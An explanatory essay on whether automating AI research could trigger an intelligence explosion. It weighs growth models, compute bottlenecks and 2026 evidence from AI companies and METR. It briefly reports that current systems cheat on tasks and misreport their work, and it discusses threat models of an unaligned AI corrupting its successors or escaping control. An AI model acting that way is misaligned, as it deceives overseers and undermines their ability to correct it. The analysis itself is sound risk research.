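AI research also needs computers for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power. They might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully, testing on smaller models and catching errors in advance. Or the extra researchers might add nothing, just as a haulage company with a fixed number of lorries might not deliver any more by hiring extra drivers.

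Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$ (sigma). It measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually holds everything back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies when compute is fixed:

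- **$\sigma$ above 1:** the condition for an explosion is the same as before, that $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.
- **$\sigma$ equal to 1:** the condition is stricter, because only part of research effort comes from labour. If labour's share is one third, $\lambda$ has to be more than three times $\beta$.
- **$\sigma$ below 1:** extra researchers soon make almost no difference. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

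Ho and Whitfill use the middle case as a baseline. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies, so they divide every estimate of $r$ by three, and all of their results are below 1. Eth and Davidson only halved their estimates to allow for fixed hardware. Dividing their original range of 1 to 4 by three instead gives roughly 0.3 to 1.3, which makes an explosion look considerably less likely.

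Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the companies used in response. Their estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

They then repeated the calculation, assuming instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The new estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

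The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how well small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about this, and point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that the ability to learn from small experiments, however useful, changes the condition for an explosion only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

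Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 annual observations and no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The first estimate of $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

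A compute bottleneck might also leave room for a great deal of progress. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case where $\sigma$ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress no more than about 30 times faster than it is today. This would not be an explosion by the model's standards, but each year at that pace would bring about 30 years of progress at the present rate.

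### Feedback through chips and money

The discussion so far has assumed that hardware stays fixed, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research that affect one another. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

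A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself can still contribute to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an explosion requires a combined strength of more than 1 and that the software loop has a strength of 0.7. If better AI also brings in money for more chips, and this adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues found that growth reached a vertical asymptote within six years if AI fully automated software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI automated further tasks quickly enough.

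The model gives some reason to think that a compute shortage would delay an explosion without preventing it. But the loops through hardware and the wider economy are slower than the software loop, because companies have to build factories and power stations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on the software loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, though they note that a successful AI company can already spend its extra revenue on more chips.

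Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Their calculation goes like this:

1. Software efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, and they assume that research effort has grown at the same rate. On that assumption, doubling research effort doubles efficiency.
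2. A doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points would have to at least double the research effort in turn. Each point would therefore have to add at least 15%.
4. Reported productivity gains among AI engineers suggest that each point has added about 9%.

At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop is not yet strong enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They call the calculation very rough, and its first step relies on incomplete data on AI companies' spending.

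Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary spurt, because of bottlenecks like those Thorstad described. If two processes each take half of the computing power for training and AI could improve only one of them, the total computing power needed would fall by at most half. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other.

### Dividing research among many workers

The standard equation accounts for duplicated work through $\lambda$, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Enough researchers could then make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right. A robot factory could not double its productivity in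 ten minutes, however many of today's engineers helped, because they would have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

AI research has the same difficulty. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything existing ones know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement when AI takes over research from humans. But the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time would still be finite, and raising it further would take more research.

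Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. Research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

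This weakens the case that Eth and Davidson made from historical data. In Trammell's model, an $r$ below 1 still rules out a software explosion, but an $r$ above 1 is not enough to predict one. We would also need to know how quickly people and AI systems learn to organise larger research teams, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents, to see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate the others' work.

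The constraint applies to the number of researchers and has less effect on other ways AI could speed up research. AI systems might develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, or think in more varied ways than they do at present, when copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

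### The time each generation takes

The standard equation treats feedback as continuous, so every small improvement in software immediately helps produce the next one. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can contribute. Ord shows that this generation time determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current value. In a continuous model with these returns, efficiency would become infinite after one year. But if each generation takes a year, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. That is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations have passed by any date and each has added a finite amount. The same is true for any fixed generation time, however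 short, and for improvements of any finite size.

According to Ord's theorem, growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the improvements add up to more than any finite amount. Large improvements cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the first generation takes two years and the *n*th is *n* times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the *n*th generation is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast, they take 2 years, 6 months, less than 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years.

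Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speeds had been doubling regularly, and Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling would then make these AI researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, the same series as in Chalmers's example of ever faster machines, and speed would become infinite after 4 years.

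In practice something would stop the doublings from getting shorter, such as the time it takes to manufacture a chip. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Speed compared with the start | Year reached without a floor | Year reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
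| 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 128 | 3.97 | 4.50 |
| 256 | 3.98 | 4.75 |

The two columns are identical up to the fourth doubling. After that, the floor allows four doublings a year, so growth stops accelerating and becomes exponential, at 2<sup>4</sup>, or sixteenfold, a year. Even so, before the end of the eighth year computers would be a million times faster than at the start.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but such short feedback loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI was replacing human researchers and shortening the loop, continue as a much faster exponential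 once the loop could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

Eth and Davidson had already considered how long each new model takes to train. They suggested that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could finish it in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. This meets the first condition of Ord's theorem, but only as long as developers can keep shortening the runs by the same proportion, which would require the 44th run to take less than a day.

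Evidence of accelerating growth would not show that an asymptote was coming. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate always leads to an asymptote. But Ord gives the example of a system whose monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth stays faster than exponential forever without reaching an asymptote. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens later. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much room there was for further acceleration.

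### More workers or better ones

Most of these models describe growth in efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given computer can supply. Ord points out that they therefore describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. If $A$ becomes a thousand times larger in the standard equation, there are a thousand times as many AI researchers, but none can solve a problem that was beyond the first one. That growth would support the version of the argument for AI risk that depends on very large numbers of machines, but it would not by itself produce machines of a higher quality than people.

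Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could hardly stay on topic. Even an infinite number of copies of it would arguably have little effect on the world. They say we have almost no data on whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary researchers or many more, so it is unclear how to put intelligence into the equation. Eth and Davidson account for new abilities by counting an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of systems would. This is a sensible way to forecast the pace of research, but it does not measure how a system's abilities compare with people's at anything else.

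The models could still underestimate what would happen. AIs doing research could make their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient, and Ord treats a model of efficiency alone as a kind of lower bound. More efficient training also allows larger models to be trained on the same computers, and larger models have often had new abilities. This is probably the best reason to expect a labour explosion to lead to more intelligent machines, but it is based on experience with past models, and the growth equation doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue.

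It may also hold for some abilities and not for others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI might keep getting better at optimising code, where a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked, but improve much more slowly at tasks where success is hard to judge or good training data are scarce. Ord similarly doubts that current methods would succeed at every kind of intellectual work, even with unlimited computing power.

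For the same reason, a vertical asymptote in one measure need not indicate unlimited intelligence. Suppose we measure an AI system by how many tasks it completes, on average, before making a mistake. A system that fails at one task in a hundred scores about 100, and one that fails at one in a million scores about a million. If the second system stops making mistakes, its score becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99.9999% to 100%. Ord warns that a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, based on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat similarly. A system could reach infinity on it by being perfectly reliable at routine computer work and still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

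## Evidence from the automation of AI research

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how far this had gone and where it might lead. It concludes that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years and that this could set off an intelligence explosion, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), although several work for companies whose progress they describe.

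### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Engineers still direct and review the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

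A second figure from Anthropic is more relevant to whether AI can replace researchers. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Chan and colleagues do not explain how Anthropic defined high-level supervision, or whether hour-long and month-long tasks counted equally. Ramez Naam, in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, points out that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

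OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the human staff did. The figure is based on how long agents run, so it includes time spent on useless ideas. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

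### Research without a known answer

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

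A model's ability to decide what to do without a score to aim at is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they do not show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

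The results are less favourable to AI when outside experts judge a whole piece of research. In "shadow evaluations" in 2026, an agent attempted the research questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so it could not look up the answers. The papers' authors rejected its attempts. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and developers have since released better models. Chan and colleagues cite a successful case in which an automated system had the idea for a paper, ran the experiments and wrote it up. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

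### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Suppose a laboratory can afford one large experiment a month, and agents take over all the preparation. The automated share of the work rises from zero to nearly 100%, but the laboratory still gets one result a month. Progress speeds up only if the agents choose better experiments or make them cheaper.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

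AI may also produce a lot of low-value work. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests this as one explanation for the eightfold increase in code. AI might greatly speed up the writing of low-stakes code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, and the extra 700 are all of this kind, the value of the day's work has risen by a factor of 1.35 to 2.4.

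Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey, and its May review cited the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. People can be wrong even about whether AI helps at all. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down.

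Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster the company as a whole was progressing, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as requiring staff to work about 40 times faster, which it describes as very hard to believe. It offers a guess that five times would be enough, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight. The METR note puts the figure at about 3.5.

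This table shows how much the disagreement matters. Its last two columns assume that overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed. For example, if labour accounts for a third of research effort, staff must work eight times as fast to double progress, because the cube root of eight is two.

| Source of estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if staff are 4 times faster | Overall speed-up if staff are 12 times faster |
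|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

By October 2026, Anthropic employees were reporting a twelvefold gain from the company's best internal model. Even if they were right, overall progress might be only 1.6 to four times as fast.

### Measuring the pace itself

A better approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, interviews with staff and test results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's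 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

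The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other abilities. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The acceleration is much less clear when unreleased models are excluded. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

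Progress has sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. A new training method can therefore raise the pace about as much as METR found, so it is hard to tell how much of the latest increase is due to AI doing research.

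Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

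In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded this public report understated the acceleration. METR's conclusion suggests that Anthropic did not exaggerate its progress, although it might have had a motive to because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

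Better data would help show whether increasing automation is speeding up AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. If the automated share kept rising while efficiency improved at the same rate as before, AI would be replacing human work without speeding up research. A company could test this more directly by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing their discoveries with those of other teams.

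### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The year and a half begins when AI has taken over all AI research, which has not happened yet. The calculation uses the standard growth equation from the previous section:

1. Ho and Whitfill estimated the parameters for three fields of AI research. On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01.
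2. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore speeds up growth by a factor of 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace.
4. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, two months and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, growth is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Software would be 512 times as efficient by then, compared with about 14 times if the pace had stayed the same.

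The result depends on having enough computing power and data. Chan and colleagues leave possible shortages out of the calculation for simplicity. The average values above give an $r$ of 1.39, which Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for limited computing power would reduce to 0.46. At that value, progress would slow down after full automation and never become ten times faster.

Even without that adjustment, a slowdown is still possible, because the 90% range for $r$ extends below 1 in two of the three fields. The value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If we set $\lambda$ to 1, the usual maximum, and keep the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is a small change compared with the effect of a compute shortage.

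The estimate could also be too conservative. It starts from today's pace, but a company that had automated all its research would probably already be moving faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, plausibly between two million and 200 million. The equation may give too little weight to gains in researcher quality.

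Training time could be another limit, since a training run can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the calculation takes only about two weeks. Developers can get around this to some extent by repeatedly improving a finished model, but Chan and colleagues do not know how much that would help.

Full automation of AI research may be near. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues project that if this trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take a person several months, though they call this extrapolation tentative. Today's systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

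### Naam's weaker feedback loop

Naam also expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. In September 2026 he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues in the previous section, the loop would need to be a little less than twice as strong to reach the threshold. Naam's estimate puts it much further below the threshold, if Naam's factor has the same meaning as theirs. A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by only 7–15%, compared with about 50% on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

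Naam also cites evidence from inside OpenAI, where models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. METR's tests suggest that Mythos Preview can complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours, but OpenAI's models reached the same success rate only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam accepts that these are different kinds of task, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

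An AI that replaced researchers would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If every 15-minute step had an 86% chance of success and one failure ruined the project, four hours of work would succeed only 9% of the time. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct mistakes. OpenAI also counted whether people had stepped in, and some of those tasks might have succeeded without help. The data are still good evidence that agents in 2026 needed supervision, but weaker evidence about how much supervised agents speed up research.

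METR's later findings suggest that the loop may be stronger than Naam thought, because a loop as weak as he described could not easily make progress 1.7 times faster within about a year. But if most of the gain came with one unusually good model, it might not be repeated. A better test would be whether progress accelerates further in 2027 without faster growth in staff or computing power. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

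### What researchers expect

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. It defined this as AI doing most research and development and making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53% of respondents considered this at least as likely as not. The respondents answered before AI agents could do much research, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

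Toner and colleagues organised a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, universities, government and other organisations. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for it, but disagreed about how likely it was. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

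Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle this, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks research consists mostly of many small improvements could see the rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic as a quarter of the way to full automation, while someone who thinks it depends on a few good decisions could reply that AI has taken over the easier quarter of the work. Both would expect the figure to keep rising for a while.

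For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. This could be because company researchers see more of the evidence, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work there.

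The interviews are weak evidence of how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some of these people by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who have published on the subject or agree to talk about it for an hour are more likely than most to think it important.

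Of the 20 participants who clearly said whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. One argued that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access to it. A startup founder disagreed, saying that AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars and need revenue to show investors. At Anthropic, the best models of October 2026 were still internal, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

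## Whether the danger depends on an explosion

Machines could become far more intelligent than people without an intelligence explosion if they kept improving at roughly the present pace for long enough. The resulting gap might take decades to open, but it could end up as wide as one that opened within a year. A gap can also open quickly and stay small if machines soon run out of ways to improve themselves.

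Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers separately how much more capable than people AI could become and how quickly it could get there. It contrasts a system that takes control before anyone can react with AI that develops over many decades and never gets much beyond the human level. To tell whether the danger depends on speed, we need a third case, in which the gap grows slowly but becomes very large.

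### What speed adds to the danger

An explosion would add four things to the argument for AI risk. People would have less time to find and fix faults, and they might have no chance to learn from moderately capable systems first. Errors or hostile aims could pass from one AI system to all its successors. A small lead over rivals could become a large one. Ord mentions all four when explaining why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous.

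Time runs short because human thought and political institutions do not speed up with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. When thought and institutions keep their usual speed, a tenfold acceleration is more like ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

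AI could also speed up safety research, and if it sped up that research as much as everything else, new faults would not appear faster than they were fixed. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, accepts that some help from AI would be useful but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. If AI takes over all alignment research, the last thing people do in the field is build the AI that does the rest, and they have to get it right. Even if people stay involved, they may end up approving whatever the AI recommends. Conitzer doubts that a judge deciding on bail would often overrule a program that labels the defendant high-risk, and judges know far more about bail than anyone knows about superhuman AI.

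How much developers can learn from weaker systems depends on how much better each new model is than the last. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI system misbehaves visibly once its ability reaches 50 and can escape human control at 100. If each model is 10% better than the one before, developers see eight models misbehave, from 50 up to 97, before one can escape. If each model is three times better, a model at 40 that looks harmless could be followed by one at 120 that can escape. Companies could reduce this risk, even if progress were fast, by testing and releasing models in smaller steps.

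An AI system's faults can pass to its successors because AI systems increasingly write the training code, prepare the data and grade the results. Ord is concerned that one unaligned system might deliberately corrupt every later one. The corruption could also be accidental, for example if a model that overrates confident answers graded the next model's training. This danger comes more from automating research than from how fast the research goes. A system that took ten years to design its successor could still corrupt it, though people would have much longer to notice.

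### What a six-month lead becomes

An AI company six months ahead of a rival progressing at the same speed could extend its lead by automating its research. If automation made the leader ten times faster while the rival continued as before, the rival would take six months to reach the point where the leader was when it automated. The leader would make five years of ordinary progress in that time, so its lead would grow from six months' worth of progress to five years' worth. That is a great deal in AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

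This calculation assumes that the rival never speeds up and learns nothing from the leader. The table shows where the two companies would be after a full year under different assumptions. Positions are in years of ordinary progress from the leader's starting point, and the last column shows how long the rival would need to reach where the leader is now.

| What happens to the rival | Leader | Rival | Lead in progress | Lead in time |
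|---|---|---|---|---|
| It continues at the old speed | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| It also speeds up tenfold when it reaches the leader's starting point | 10 | 5 | 5 years | 6 months |
| It makes no discoveries of its own but shares the public ideas behind 90% of the leader's progress | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 years | 2 months |
| It speeds up tenfold at the same moment as the leader | 10 | 9.5 | 6 months | 18 days |
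| It copies the leader's latest model at the end of the year | 10 | 10 | None | None |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such leads could be large enough for world domination even if AI caused only something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be three years to about four months. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage in this way.

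Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo still thought that a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research.

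At tenfold speed, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress, which is short of the 30 years that Kokotajlo's standard requires. Research would have to speed up 60-fold for a six-month lead to be enough. But the 30-year figure comes from ships and aircraft, and nobody knows how many years of AI progress would give a comparable advantage. The leader would also have to turn its ideas into weapons, money or influence, and faster research would not shorten the time that takes.

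Copying a model can close a gap much faster than research can, but it doesn't give a rival all of the leader's advantages. Suppose the rival in the last row has half as much computing power as the leader and therefore progresses only half as fast. Six months after the theft, it is again two and a half years of ordinary progress behind.

Rivals have copied protected technology before, though sometimes slowly. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion to speed up research much more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people. If he is right, a delay like the Soviet one would matter far more in an explosion.

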